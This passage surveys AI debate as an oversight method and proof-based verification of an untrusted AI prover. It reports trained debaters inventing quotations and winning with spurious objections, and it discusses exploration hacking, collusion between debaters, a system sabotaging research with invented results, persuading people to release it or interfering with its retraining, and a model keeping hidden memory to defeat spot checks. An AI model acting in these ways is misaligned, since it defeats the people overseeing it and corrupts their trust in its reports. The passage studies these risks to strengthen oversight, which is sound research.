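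They then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Bob now invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice was allowed to reply, accuracy returned almost to its level in debates with the normal judge. Her replies used capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics, so the verdicts could improve without both debaters arguing honestly.

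In another test, Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately when the researchers trained him on the correct answers, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A debater may therefore be able to identify the true side and still fail to find a strategy $h$ that persuades this judge reliably enough to satisfy $v(h,t)\ge1-\delta$.

Two other studies from 2026 had different results. Lennie Wells and co-authors also trained debaters on mathematics, but with easier problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues imitated training by generating up to 20 solutions to a coding problem and keeping the one most likely to win. With the judge alone, this raised the solver's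 win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed the effect. Choosing the best of several critiques gave small further gains that were not statistically significant, and the test used ten problems.

### Assigned sides and short debates

In the digit experiment, the New York University debates and the studies by Carro, Liu and their co-authors, the researchers assigned the correct answer to one side. Their results show how often an honest debater wins, but not whether there will be one. The results also depend on who debated. An accuracy of 84 per cent estimates $v(s,t)$ for the people who took part, whereas existence requires one honest strategy that does well against every $t$. The figure might be lower with better liars or higher with better honest debaters.

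The critics in the study by Elasky and colleagues could choose their side, so their mistakes are evidence about whether a debate will include an honest debater. In most of those mistakes, the critic agreed with a wrong solution, so nobody argued for the truth. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores stayed within 3 points of the critic's. These critics had no training that rewarded them for finding errors.

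Kenton and colleagues gave Bob a reason to object by rewarding him whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later. One of the two was always on the correct side of the question put to the judge, because Alice's final answer was either right or wrong, but that debater's arguments were not necessarily sound. Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack those as well, often with quibbles about the wording of the problem.

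The researchers also prompted Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but training brought her accuracy back to about the usual peak. They describe this as a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a dishonest habit that a model has already learned.

These experiments provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments because most of the debates were shallow. Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time whether or not they saw anything after the opening statements. They add that the theory of obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their format. Kenton and colleagues' main experiment allowed one critique of up to 150 words. That is enough to point out a wrong line in a solution, but it doesn't test whether Bob can find a flaw hidden under many levels of subclaims, which the 2020 debaters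 sometimes couldn't do.

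## How training is meant to supply an honest debater

A developer who wants to train a system on questions nobody can check can't assign the correct answer to one debater, so competition has to produce the honest debater instead. The argument that it will goes like this:

1. The game is zero-sum.
2. An honest strategy wins against every opponent.
3. Training finds play that is close to optimal.
4. Therefore, the trained debaters are honest.

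The theorems and experiments described so far mostly concern the second premise. There is much less evidence that training finds near-optimal play, and the conclusion is somewhat too strong even if an honest strategy always wins.

### What equilibrium does and doesn't imply

Suppose a question has one true and one false answer. Debaters who give the same answer each win half the time, and a debater with the true answer beats one with the false answer 90 per cent of the time. Alice's chances of winning are then:

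| | Bob gives the true answer | Bob gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives the true answer | 50% | 90% |
| Alice gives the false answer | 10% | 50% |

Whatever Bob does, Alice raises her chance of winning by 40 percentage points by giving the true answer, and the same is true for Bob. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to give the true answer. If both gave the false answer, either could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent by switching.

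This argument applies only to answers, not to every statement in the debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also defines honesty narrowly, as giving correct answers.

Real training also stops short of an exact equilibrium. Suppose each debater could still improve its average chance of winning by one percentage point. With the numbers in the table, both could then be giving the false answer to one question in 40. If the judge were so poor that the truth won only 51 per cent of the time, both could give the false answer to every question and still be within one point of optimal play. Training therefore has to get closer to equilibrium when the judge favours the truth only weakly.

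Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters near an equilibrium would still try to be honest, sometimes missing an argument but not misleading on purpose. They called this hope "far from a solid argument". When UK AISI posted a version of the safety case online, one reader doubted that two superhuman debaters would end up explaining difficult truths to the judge, and thought they might compete to manipulate the judge instead. A co-author replied that they were also unsure, but thought recursive debate should help because a debater can lose over a single manipulative step and can't hide it among many other claims.

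### Why the prover has to go first

In the table above, giving the true answer is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other debater does. The protocol of Li and colleagues gives the honest debater a guarantee of this kind, but in prover-estimator debate Bob's best strategy depends on how Alice plays.

A simple game shows the difference. Alice hides a fault in one of a program's two modules, and Bob can check only one. Alice scores 1 if he misses the fault and −1 if he finds it.

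| | Bob checks module 1 | Bob checks module 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice puts the fault in module 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Alice puts the fault in module 2 | 1 | −1 |

If the players choose at the same time, the only Nash equilibrium is for each to toss a coin, and Bob finds the fault half the time. If Alice must choose a module first and Bob knows which one she chose, he finds the fault every time. This second version is a Stackelberg game, with Alice as leader and Bob as follower. Bob has a perfect reply to each of Alice's two choices, but no single strategy of his finds the fault every time against both.

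Alice is the leader in prover-estimator debate too. Her whole strategy, which for an AI system is the trained network, stays fixed while Bob finds his best reply to it, though he doesn't see her next message in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that Alice has to lead because their proof builds Bob's strategy from hers, so it needs a particular Alice to start from. They add that an honest Alice doesn't need to know anything about Bob, because she answers truthfully whoever he is.

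So Bob has to catch up whenever training changes Alice. If both learn at the same time, they may keep adapting to each other without settling. For example, Alice might move the fault to module 2 as soon as Bob has learned to check module 1. Irving and colleagues describe a similar cycle in ordinary debate. Both agents learn to be honest, they forget how to expose lies because neither tells any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this. The first version of AlphaGo, the Go program, used such a pool, but later versions did not. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory under which self-play should reliably converge to optimal play.

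Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove how close to equilibrium training must get. Let $\epsilon$ be a small number, $\rho$ the stability parameter and $d$ the number of rounds. Suppose the play is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which neither debater falls short of its best choice by more than some amount $\alpha$, with

$$\alpha<\frac{\epsilon}{\rho^{d+1}}.$$

Then Alice answers more than $1-5\epsilon$ of the questions correctly, provided that suitable arguments exist for nearly all of them. For the program with 64 blocks of code, $\rho$ was 4 and $d$ was 3. To guarantee that Alice is right more than 95 per cent of the time, $\epsilon$ must be 0.01, so $\alpha$ must be below $0.01/256$, or about 0.00004, while the human verdict at the end of the same debate can be worth nearly 1. If Alice's total reward typically varied by 0.1 from one debate to the next, a developer would need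 about 6.6 million debates just to measure her average reward to a precision of $\alpha$.

### Games with too many moves to list

A payoff table for a real debate would need a row for every statement a debater could make. If each statement is 1,000 bits long, about one sentence of plain text, the table would have $2^{1000}$ rows. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, asked whether players can learn an equilibrium without going through every row.

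They measure progress by regret, the difference between what a player earned over $T$ rounds and what the best single choice would have earned in hindsight. If both players in a zero-sum game bring their average regret close to zero, their average play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. With $N$ possible statements, a known method keeps total regret within a constant multiple of

$$\sqrt{T\ln N}.$$

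For $N=2^{1000}$, $\ln N$ is about 693. If we ignore the constant factor, average regret falls to 0.01 after about seven million rounds. That is a lot of debates, but the number grows in proportion to the length of a statement, not the number of possible statements.

The method relies on an oracle that can find the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far, after adding random noise to the value of each option. The noise is essential because, as earlier work had shown, no efficient method can in general keep regret below the order of $\sqrt N$ with exact best replies alone. In the game with two modules, if Bob always made the exact best reply to Alice's past choices, she could predict which module he would check and put the fault in the other.

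Chen and colleagues added noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5 about 100 of the easier QuALITY questions. They either added noise to the judge's scores before showing them to the debaters, let the debaters choose their words more randomly, or did both. Each change increased the share of correct verdicts, but only the combination had a statistically significant effect (one-sided p = 0.045), and it would not be significant after correcting for testing three versions. The debaters also received no training, so the experiment doesn't test whether training reaches an equilibrium.

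A more serious limitation is that the theory counts a call to the oracle as a single step, even though finding the best reply can be the hardest part of a debate and may be infeasible when the argument is obfuscated. Real training also makes small changes to a network's weights, with no guarantee that these lead to the best reply.

The safety case sketch offers little more support for this step. It notes that an equilibrium can be found quickly for small Stackelberg games written out as tables, but it calls this weak evidence and says that debate isn't such a game. AISI thinks constructing Bob in prover-estimator debate probably requires exponential time in general, and has asked researchers either to prove this or to find natural assumptions that allow a faster algorithm.

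The most direct practical evidence comes from the mathematics study by Kenton and colleagues, who had the correct answers to check against. For future work, they suggest studying "fuzzy" tasks that a program can't check, where oversight would be most valuable.

### Two copies with the same blind spot

A zero-sum reward gives Bob an incentive to expose Alice's mistakes, but he can't expose mistakes he shares. Suppose an unrelated model would notice 80 per cent of Alice's errors, while a copy of her would notice only 10 per cent. Training two copies against each other would then leave most of her errors unpunished. The developer couldn't tell from the win rates, since evenly matched copies each win about half the time whether or not they are right. The rewards wouldn't reveal the problem either, since they would level off just as they would at an honest equilibrium.

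Using a different model for Bob would reduce the overlap, but could make the match less even. Irving and colleagues suggest improving play in another way, by letting each agent see the other's internal activations from earlier turns. This would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not always trivial to refute. It wouldn't help with a shared blind spot, because a debater that believes its own mistake isn't lying.

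### Debaters that cooperate

Irving and colleagues concluded that rewarding both debaters when they both seem honest would make things worse. The idea is appealing because training a powerful AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. But nobody can define honesty in advance well enough to reward it directly, and two debaters could earn the bonus by agreeing on a false story that sounds consistent.

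If rewards depend only on winning, no agreement between the debaters can benefit both, because their rewards always add up to the same total. This holds even if they remember earlier debates and could take turns letting each other win. Irving and colleagues therefore argue that memory doesn't change optimal play.

Rewarding only victory encourages a debater who is behind to take risks, because a bigger loss is penalised no more than a small one. Suppose Alice will certainly lose by 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, if she stays honest. A misleading claim would give her a 30 per cent chance of winning by 0.1 and a 70 per cent chance of losing by 0.6. If only winning counts, she does better by misleading. If her reward is the margin itself, she does better by staying honest, which scores −0.2, while the misleading claim scores −0.39 on average. Irving and colleagues suggest this kind of scoring,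 with Bob receiving the opposite of Alice's score so that the game stays zero-sum. The judge then has to estimate how well each side did, which is harder than naming a winner.

Neither way of scoring prevents cooperation if the debaters care about something other than their scores. A reader of the UK AISI post suggested that advanced systems might value escaping human control more than any reward in the game. The debaters' interests would then not be zero-sum, even though their scores still were. In the first table above, a debater would keep giving the false answer if it valued a shared deception more than a 40-percentage-point increase in its chance of winning.

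One author shared this worry but replied that training should work against such cooperation. A debater who deliberately ignores a flaw in the other's argument gets less reward than it would by pointing the flaw out. If it ever does point one out during training, the reward makes it more likely to do so again, whatever it wanted. The author added that the sketch barely addresses cooperation between the debaters and an AI judge, though a judge would need much less ability than the debaters and might be incapable of cooperating with them.

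### Behaviour that training never sees

This reply works only if the debater sometimes points out the flaw. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. If a debater would raise a particular objection once in a million debates, the objection has less than a 10 per cent chance of coming up in a training run of 100,000 debates.

Rewards may level off well before the debaters reach their best play. This can happen because a good argument is hard to find. It could also happen because a model avoids behaviour that training would reward, so that training doesn't change it, which researchers call exploration hacking.

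The safety case sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. It offers several early ideas for obtaining one but says that nobody currently knows how to do it robustly. It sees an advantage in framing the problem this way, because developers would only have to ask whether a model could earn more reward, without having to define or detect hidden intentions.

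Another commenter on the UK AISI post thought this moved most of the alignment problem into the guarantee. In the worst case, a model would have to tell us anything it knows that we could verify, and getting it to do that may be nearly as hard as aligning it. The commenter thought handling some cases at limited capability seemed very doable, but expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so developers wouldn't know when they had reached the necessary level. The objection is strong against any claim that debate works for every possible system, but weaker against the sketch, which assumes a system that isn't extremely superhuman.

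### A much weaker opponent

If Bob is too weak to expose Alice's lies, training rewards her for telling them. Using one network for both debaters gives them the same knowledge, but it doesn't make their jobs equally hard. In prover-estimator debate, for example, the theorem allows Bob considerably more computation than Alice.

Even when both debaters have the same job, speaking order can give one an advantage. Irving and colleagues suggest that they could speak at the same time, or debate each question twice with their positions swapped. The judge could also give one side a head start in points, as in Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points. These changes address an unfair speaking order, but they don't help if Alice's false argument is easy to make and hard to refute, because Bob would face the same difficulty in either position.

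### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular way. Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving sketch one for a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research. One copy of the system advises the developers but can't run code. Another does research in a data centre with no outside connection. It works on a question for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is that the system sabotages the research, for instance by inventing results.

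The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a fixed limit while the system is in use.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The first two claims connect success in debate with correct answers. Besides the exploration guarantee, they depend on a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, reliable human judgment, and a full version of the debate that would reach the truth if anyone could run it. That last condition can fail even when the judge makes no mistakes, for example if Alice switches between two meanings of a word from one subclaim to the next. Cross-examination can catch this trick, but prover-estimator debate can't, and the authors hope a future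 protocol will combine the two.

The third claim is needed because a system that was honest in training may behave differently later. It might face new kinds of questions, or it might have been honest only to get through training. So the system keeps debating each of its answers and actions during use, and the developers regularly retrain it with the same rewards. A finished paper also has to survive several debates before anyone relies on it.

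Continued training corrects mistakes after they happen, so it is useful only if no single mistake is disastrous. Let $c$ be the most damage one decision can do, $k$ the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and $T$ the total number of decisions. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system can be kept to the order of

$$c\,k\sqrt T.$$

Ignoring a constant, this is about $100{,}000\,c$ for $k=100$ and a million decisions, or a tenth of $c$ per decision. After 100 million decisions, the average falls to a hundredth of $c$. But if one decision could destroy everything of value, $c$ would be the whole of that value, and the formula would offer no protection. This is why the sketch covers only low-stakes settings, where it takes many bad decisions to cause serious harm.

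The fourth claim also depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a research run involves 1,000 actions, 1 per cent of them are bad on average, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If errors are independent, about one run in five million reaches 30. But the average would also be 1 per cent if every third run had 30 bad actions and the others had none. A system that chose when to misbehave would have reason to concentrate its errors like this. The paper assumes that every error is as harmful as possible, and it relies on retraining during a run to keep errors from building up. Resetting the data centre is supposed to stop different runs from working together, although the paper acknowledges that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

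A reader of the UK AISI post expected such a system to persuade people to let it out. One author agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the sketch, because people might not keep to the planned restrictions, or the system might interfere with its own retraining. The authors hope to extend the argument to high-stakes settings, perhaps by debating many possible actions before the system takes any, but they are far from confident that this will work.

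Accurate answers leave other risks open even in a low-stakes setting. Holland and colleagues show that a correct verdict does not limit what else a debate's transcript conveys. A research paper can also mislead through what it emphasises, even if every statement in it is true. The sketch lists as an open problem how far honest answers to questions lead to safe actions when a system does research by itself.

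*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to identify and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have mostly written theirs to justify a system that is already built. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it includes training during use and identifies missing evidence before the system is built. But it works through only one of the three dangers it names for the research copy, sabotage through false papers, and leaves malicious code and escape from the data centre to other arguments. Its authors don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from it, mainly because the exploration guarantee is missing and nobody has shown that human judgment is reliable enough.

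## Checking answers when no debater can be assumed honest

Nobody can yet show that training will produce an honest debater, so some cryptographers and complexity theorists have asked what a judge can check with help from a single AI system that may be lying. The judge has to reject a wrong answer whatever the system says, while using far fewer human judgments than working out the answer directly would take, and for some tasks no method can meet both requirements.

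### One answer that changes everything

Suppose a prover claims that a lawyer would approve all 1,000 passages of a contract, and the verifier can ask the lawyer about only ten of them. When the claim is true, an honest prover can always convince the verifier. In those runs, the verifier may choose its questions based on coin tosses and the prover's messages, but there must be at least one passage that it asks about no more than 1 per cent of the time.

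Now suppose that this passage is bad and all the others are good. A dishonest prover can send exactly the messages that an honest one would send about a good contract. The verifier notices nothing unless it happens to ask about the bad passage, so it accepts at least 99 per cent of the time. In general, for every verifier that asks about $v$ of $T$ passages, there is a bad contract that it accepts with probability at least

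$$1-\frac vT.$$

The verifier would have to ask about at least 667 passages to be fooled no more than a third of the time. Extra rounds and cryptography don't help, because the dishonest prover follows the honest procedure with one answer changed and never has to compute anything difficult.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove that the limit remains in the random oracle model (ROM), where the oracle's answers are random instead of the worst case for the verifier. Some computations of $t$ steps have no proof that a verifier can check with a number of queries growing more slowly than $t$. This holds even if the two sides can exchange many messages, the verifier has plenty of computing time, and the proof only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

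Debate avoids the limit because Bob can identify the bad passage in about ten bits. Without him, the verifier needs hundreds of human judgments to make up for the missing information.

### Robust computations and spot checks

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues get around the obstacle by restricting the task. They call a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. Let $C^O(x)$ be the correct output on input $x$, and let $C(x,w)$ be the output if the computation uses a list $w$ of claimed answers instead. If there are $\ell$ questions and $q_j(w)$ is the $j$th one, robustness means that

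$$\#\{j : w_j\neq O(q_j(w))\}\le\varepsilon\ell \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C(x,w)=C^O(x).$$

For example, suppose a company wants to know whether more than half of 10,000 customer complaints describe a safety fault, and a person has to read a complaint to decide. In fact, 4,900 of them do. A prover that wants to report a majority needs at least 101 wrong answers, which is more than 1 per cent. The verifier has the prover settle on an answer for every complaint, then picks 300 at random and has people read those. The chance of missing every wrong answer is about

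$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05.$$

The number of checks depends on $\varepsilon$ but not on the number of complaints, so 300 checks would also be enough for ten million complaints with the same proportions. So few are enough because a single mismatch in the prover's list exposes a lie. Without a list, the company would have to distinguish 49 per cent from 50 per cent by sampling, which means reading about 27,000 complaints from a very large pile for a similar error rate.

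If 4,999 complaints described a fault, two false answers would reverse the result, and 300 checks would catch one of them only about 6 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues require robustness for every possible input, which excludes a simple majority vote because some inputs are nearly tied. Guan and colleagues require it only for the input at hand. This covers more tasks, but a verifier without the true answers may be unable to determine whether the input is robust. For a simple count, the verifier can guard against this by requiring a wider margin, such as 5,101 reported faults. Finding a suitable margin for a complicated computation may be much harder.

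Chen and colleagues consider robustness natural for human judgment because people make mistakes, so an output that depends on a few answers isn't very meaningful. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people.

Redundancy of this kind doesn't solve the problem with the contract. Suppose 25 lawyers vote on each passage and all of them reject passage 613. To pass the contract, a dishonest prover has to falsify 13 of the 25,000 votes, or about 0.05 per cent. With one lawyer per passage, it had to falsify 0.1 per cent of the answers. Majority votes correct random mistakes, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its false votes on one passage. To catch the lie 95 per cent of the time, the verifier would have to check more than 5,000 votes, compared with 950 passages when each had one lawyer. Chen and colleagues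 leave a general theory of redundancy as an open problem.

### Fixing the answers in advance

A spot check works only if the prover settles on its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could answer those truthfully and put its lies elsewhere. But the full list may be too long for the verifier to read. One of Chen and colleagues' protocols solves this with cryptography:

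1. The prover lists every question and answer, computes a short fingerprint of the list, and sends the fingerprint.
2. The prover shows that the listed answers lead to the claimed output. The list now stands in for the oracle, so an established proof method works.
3. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random. The prover reveals them, with evidence that they match the fingerprint.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

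For $\varepsilon=1$ per cent, the verifier checks 200 entries and misses every false one about 13 per cent of the time. The guarantee holds only against provers that can't find two lists with the same fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that use no cryptography and hold against provers with unlimited computing power. These let the verifier examine a few places in a long text and reject any text that is far from valid.

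Questions that depend on earlier answers make this harder. Suppose the first question about a complaint is which part failed, and the second is whether engineers had warned about that part. If the prover names the wrong part, it can still answer the second question truthfully, so checking only that answer won't reveal the error. The verifier therefore also has to confirm that each question it samples is the one a correct run of the computation would reach, which depends on earlier answers the verifier hasn't read.

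Chen and colleagues handle this without cryptography by working backwards from the last level of questions to the first, with a separate proof for each level. Each proof shows only that the prover's answers fit some list close to the right one, so a dishonest prover could use a different nearby list each time. To prevent this, the prover has to send a checksum for each level at the start. The checksum is a short string that no two nearby lists share, so the prover can't switch between them.

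### An oracle with algebraic structure

Chen and colleagues have a separate result for fragile computations whose oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial $G$ that encodes all the questions and another, $F$, that encodes all the answers. It then proves that these questions and answers lead to the claimed output. If the answers are correct, then $F(z)=O(G(z))$ at every point $z$. The verifier picks a random point $u$, gets $G(u)$ and $F(u)$ from the prover, and asks the oracle one question to test whether

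$$F(u)=O(G(u)).$$

Two different polynomials of degree at most $k$ agree at no more than $k$ points. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 1,000, $k$ is a billion. If there are $2^{128}$ points to choose from, a false $F$ passes with probability below 1 in $10^{29}$. The proof of IP = PSPACE uses the same idea.

The random point $G(u)$ almost certainly isn't a real question, so the oracle has to give meaningful answers to questions that nobody would ask. A lawyer can't do this, but a database can if someone extends its entries to a polynomial, although computing the value at one new point generally requires reading the whole database. Chen and colleagues call the result a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

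The four protocols need the following resources, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here $n$ is the length of the input, $D$ is the longest chain of steps in the computation, $d$ is the number of levels of questions, and $2^{-\sigma}$ is the chance of accepting a false output in each of the first two protocols.

| Kind of task | Secure against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds | Verifier's computing time |
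|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | Any prover | $\sigma/\varepsilon$ | $D$ | $\sigma(\varepsilon\ell D+1/\varepsilon+n)$ |
| Robust, questions depend on earlier answers | Any prover | $\sigma d/\varepsilon$ | $dD$ | $\sigma d(\varepsilon\ell D+1/\varepsilon+n)$ |
| Robust, with cryptography | Provers with limited computing power | $1/\varepsilon$ | Constant | $1/\varepsilon+n$ |
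| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | Provers with limited computing power | 1 | Nearly constant | $n$ |

The protocols without cryptography require a lot of computation from the verifier's software because of the term $\varepsilon\ell D$. With a million questions, a chain of 100 steps and $\varepsilon=1$ per cent, this term equals a million, although people would answer only hundreds of questions.

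### Questioning the same saved state

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues removed this drawback, again without cryptography, by resetting the model between questions, which developers can do to an AI model but not to a person. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model therefore answers the second question with no memory of the first.

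If the verifier asked for entries 613 and 4,032 of the model's record in one conversation, the model could adapt its second answer to the first question. If the verifier instead restores the same saved state before each question, each answer depends only on that state and the entry requested. The saved state therefore determines the answer to every question, as if the model had already written out the whole record. Cross-examination in debate works similarly, but the questions usually come from an opponent who knows where to look.

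The protocol has four steps:

1. The model runs the computation and encodes the complete record with an error-correcting code, so that any two different records have encodings that differ in many places.
2. The verifier reads a few symbols of the encoding to check that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output.
3. It picks $(\ln 6)/\varepsilon$ oracle questions at random, rounded up, and recovers them and the recorded answers with the model's help.
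4. It puts those questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

For $\varepsilon=1$ per cent, the verifier asks 180 questions and has less than a 1/6 chance of catching none of the false answers. The two other ways to cheat, encoding an invalid record and misreporting what the record contains, each add at most 1/12. The verifier therefore accepts a false output with probability at most 1/3. Running the protocol 13 times, restoring the starting state before each run, reduces this probability to less than one in a million and takes 2,340 questions.

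The theorem covers robust computations with $S$ steps, an input of length $n$ and an output of length $m$. The verifier first reads a description of the computation, which takes time roughly proportional to $n+m+S$. It can reuse this work for other inputs. For a fixed chance of error, each check then takes about $n+m+1/\varepsilon$ time, up to logarithmic factors, and requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ questions. The honest model's work is roughly proportional to that of the original computation. The guarantee holds even if a dishonest model has unlimited computing power.

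Guan and colleagues see avoiding cryptography as an advantage when the prover may be a very capable AI system. They cite recent results, found by AI systems and still under review, that, if correct, would refute a standard assumption about hard problems and weaken a widely used form of encryption.

The guarantee fails if the model has any memory that the verifier doesn't restore. A model that could write to a file or send a message between questions could keep a record of what the verifier had asked. A saved state must also include the source of any random numbers the model uses. Guan and colleagues suggest running the model on trusted hardware or in a virtual machine. The verifier then has to trust the machine's isolation instead of a debater, and that isolation is harder to ensure for an agent that uses tools and the internet.

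### Eighty questions about 67 million views

Guan and colleagues tested how many resources their protocol uses with a judge like the one in the 2018 digit experiment, a classifier that sees six pixels of a handwritten digit. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and outputs whether most of its verdicts favour a given digit. They varied the number of verdicts from $2^8$ (256) to $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) and capped the chance of accepting a false output at $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion.

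| Verdicts in the computation | Median questions asked by the verifier | Time to compute directly | Verifier's time, relative to direct computation | Prover's time, relative to direct computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2^8$ | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| $2^{16}$ | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46.2 times | 117 times |
| $2^{22}$ | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 times | 60.9 times |
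| $2^{24}$ | 78 | 3.83 milliseconds | 0.39 times | 59.2 times |
| $2^{26}$ | 80 | 15.51 milliseconds | 0.12 times | 58.8 times |

The number of questions barely changed because the median robustness stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. Checking became faster than direct computation once the computation required about seven million verdicts. This comparison is unfavorable to the protocol because the researchers had computed the classifier's verdicts in advance, and looking one up takes less than a billionth of a second. If each verdict required a person or a large model, checking would become faster at much smaller computations.

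The experiment measures the resources used and gives little evidence about whether real tasks are robust. The researchers chose the 50 images partly because their smallest computations had a robustness of at least 1/8. They acknowledge that a verifier could estimate this kind of majority without a prover by sampling about as many verdicts itself. A prover becomes necessary when a computation does more than take a majority of the answers or uses them to choose later questions, which these computations don't do. The reported runs used honest provers, so only the proof supports the claim of protection against dishonest ones.

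In a second test, Guan and colleagues compared rewinding with Flock, an efficient cryptographic proof system, on a computation without an oracle. The prover ran about twice as fast with rewinding. It didn't need to compute fingerprints, and the verifier could use a lower security setting because a dishonest prover gets only one attempt per run, whereas a prover that works offline can keep trying until a false proof happens to pass.

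### Proofs for long tasks

An AI agent may work on a task for days, and the verifier may not want to question it after every step. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) constructs short proofs that the agent can update as it works, without storing or repeating its earlier steps. For robust computations, the verifier asks on the order of $\lambda/\varepsilon$ questions, where $\lambda$ is a security setting. If $\lambda$ is 128 and $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent, that is 12,800 questions times a constant.

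The verifier needs a secret key to hide which answers it will check. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that without one, no predictable verifier can work with both few questions and short public settings, even for a simple majority vote. The proofs also require every intermediate state that the verifier checks to be robust, since a robust final output may come from a fragile intermediate result.

Goldwasser and Kalai can drop the robustness condition if the oracle signs its answers. A digital signature on each question and answer shows that the prover didn't invent the answer, so anyone can check the proof without consulting the oracle. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes similar proofs that also reveal nothing except that the claim is true. Signatures suit a database or an online service, which can sign every answer it supplies, but they don't reduce the work of a human judge.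 To prove that all 1,000 passages of a contract are acceptable, the prover would need 1,000 signed approvals, so the lawyer would have to read every passage.

### What the honest debater buys

| | Debate | Proofs with one untrusted prover |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | One debater has to play the honest strategy, or argue as well as one who does | Nobody has to be honest to keep the judge from accepting a false answer |
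| Ability | The opponent has to be capable enough to expose a false claim | The prover can be far more capable than the judge, provided that it can't break any cryptography the proof uses |
| Tasks | Fragile tasks too, if the honest debater can write out and check every step | Robust computations, or oracles that are low-degree polynomials |
| Judge's work | As little as one question to a person | On the order of $1/\varepsilon$ questions for robust tasks, plus calculations by computer |
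| Formal description | Instructions in ordinary language can be enough | A complete circuit that specifies every question to the oracle |

The table compares the best case for debate, in which people's answers are fixed, with proofs for unsigned oracles. When people disagree, doubly-efficient debate with its published constants needs millions of answers to settle one dispute. Prover-estimator debate works with large claims that nobody has written out in full, but it rewards a correct answer only if the argument for it is stable.

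The table leaves out one advantage of proofs with one prover. Their guarantee doesn't depend on training, so it applies to any model that meets the protocol's conditions, including one that training has made dishonest. But a dishonest prover can fail to give a valid proof, in which case the judge avoids a false answer without learning the true one. In a debate, by contrast, an honest debater who disagrees with a false claim can defend the correct answer.

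### Robustness and stability

Robustness, like the stability condition in prover-estimator debate, limits how much a few errors can change a conclusion. Without stability, prover-estimator debate may fail to reward a correct answer, but it still gives a dishonest Alice no advantage on average. A spot check without robustness may instead accept a false output, although an honest prover still succeeds.

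Robustness also gives every question the same weight. Suppose a diagnosis depends on only one of the 100 results in a patient's file, a blood test. A false answer about the blood test would change the diagnosis, and ten random checks would miss it 90 per cent of the time. The argument is still as stable as possible, with $\rho=1$, because the diagnosis can be wrong only as often as that one answer. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob would always choose to check the blood test.

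### From circuits to ordinary questions

The examples that motivate this work are harder than the tasks the theorems cover. Chen and colleagues begin with a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. Guan and colleagues describe a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. A single email might prove a violation. The model could then wrongly clear the company by giving one false answer about that email, so the task isn't robust. A claim that the company broke the law is easier to check, because the model can cite the email for an expert to read.

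Someone also has to write down the whole computation in advance. For the company records, they would have to specify which pages an expert should see, what to ask about them and how to combine the replies. Doubly-efficient debate also starts from a written procedure, although its steps can be instructions in ordinary language. The open problems listed by Chen and colleagues include how to verify a task when nobody can describe how to do it. Developers face this problem when they train an AI system to do something people can't do.

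The theorems assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question and that an honest prover knows that answer. But a model that predicts human judgments will sometimes be wrong. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 checks, even if it is honest.

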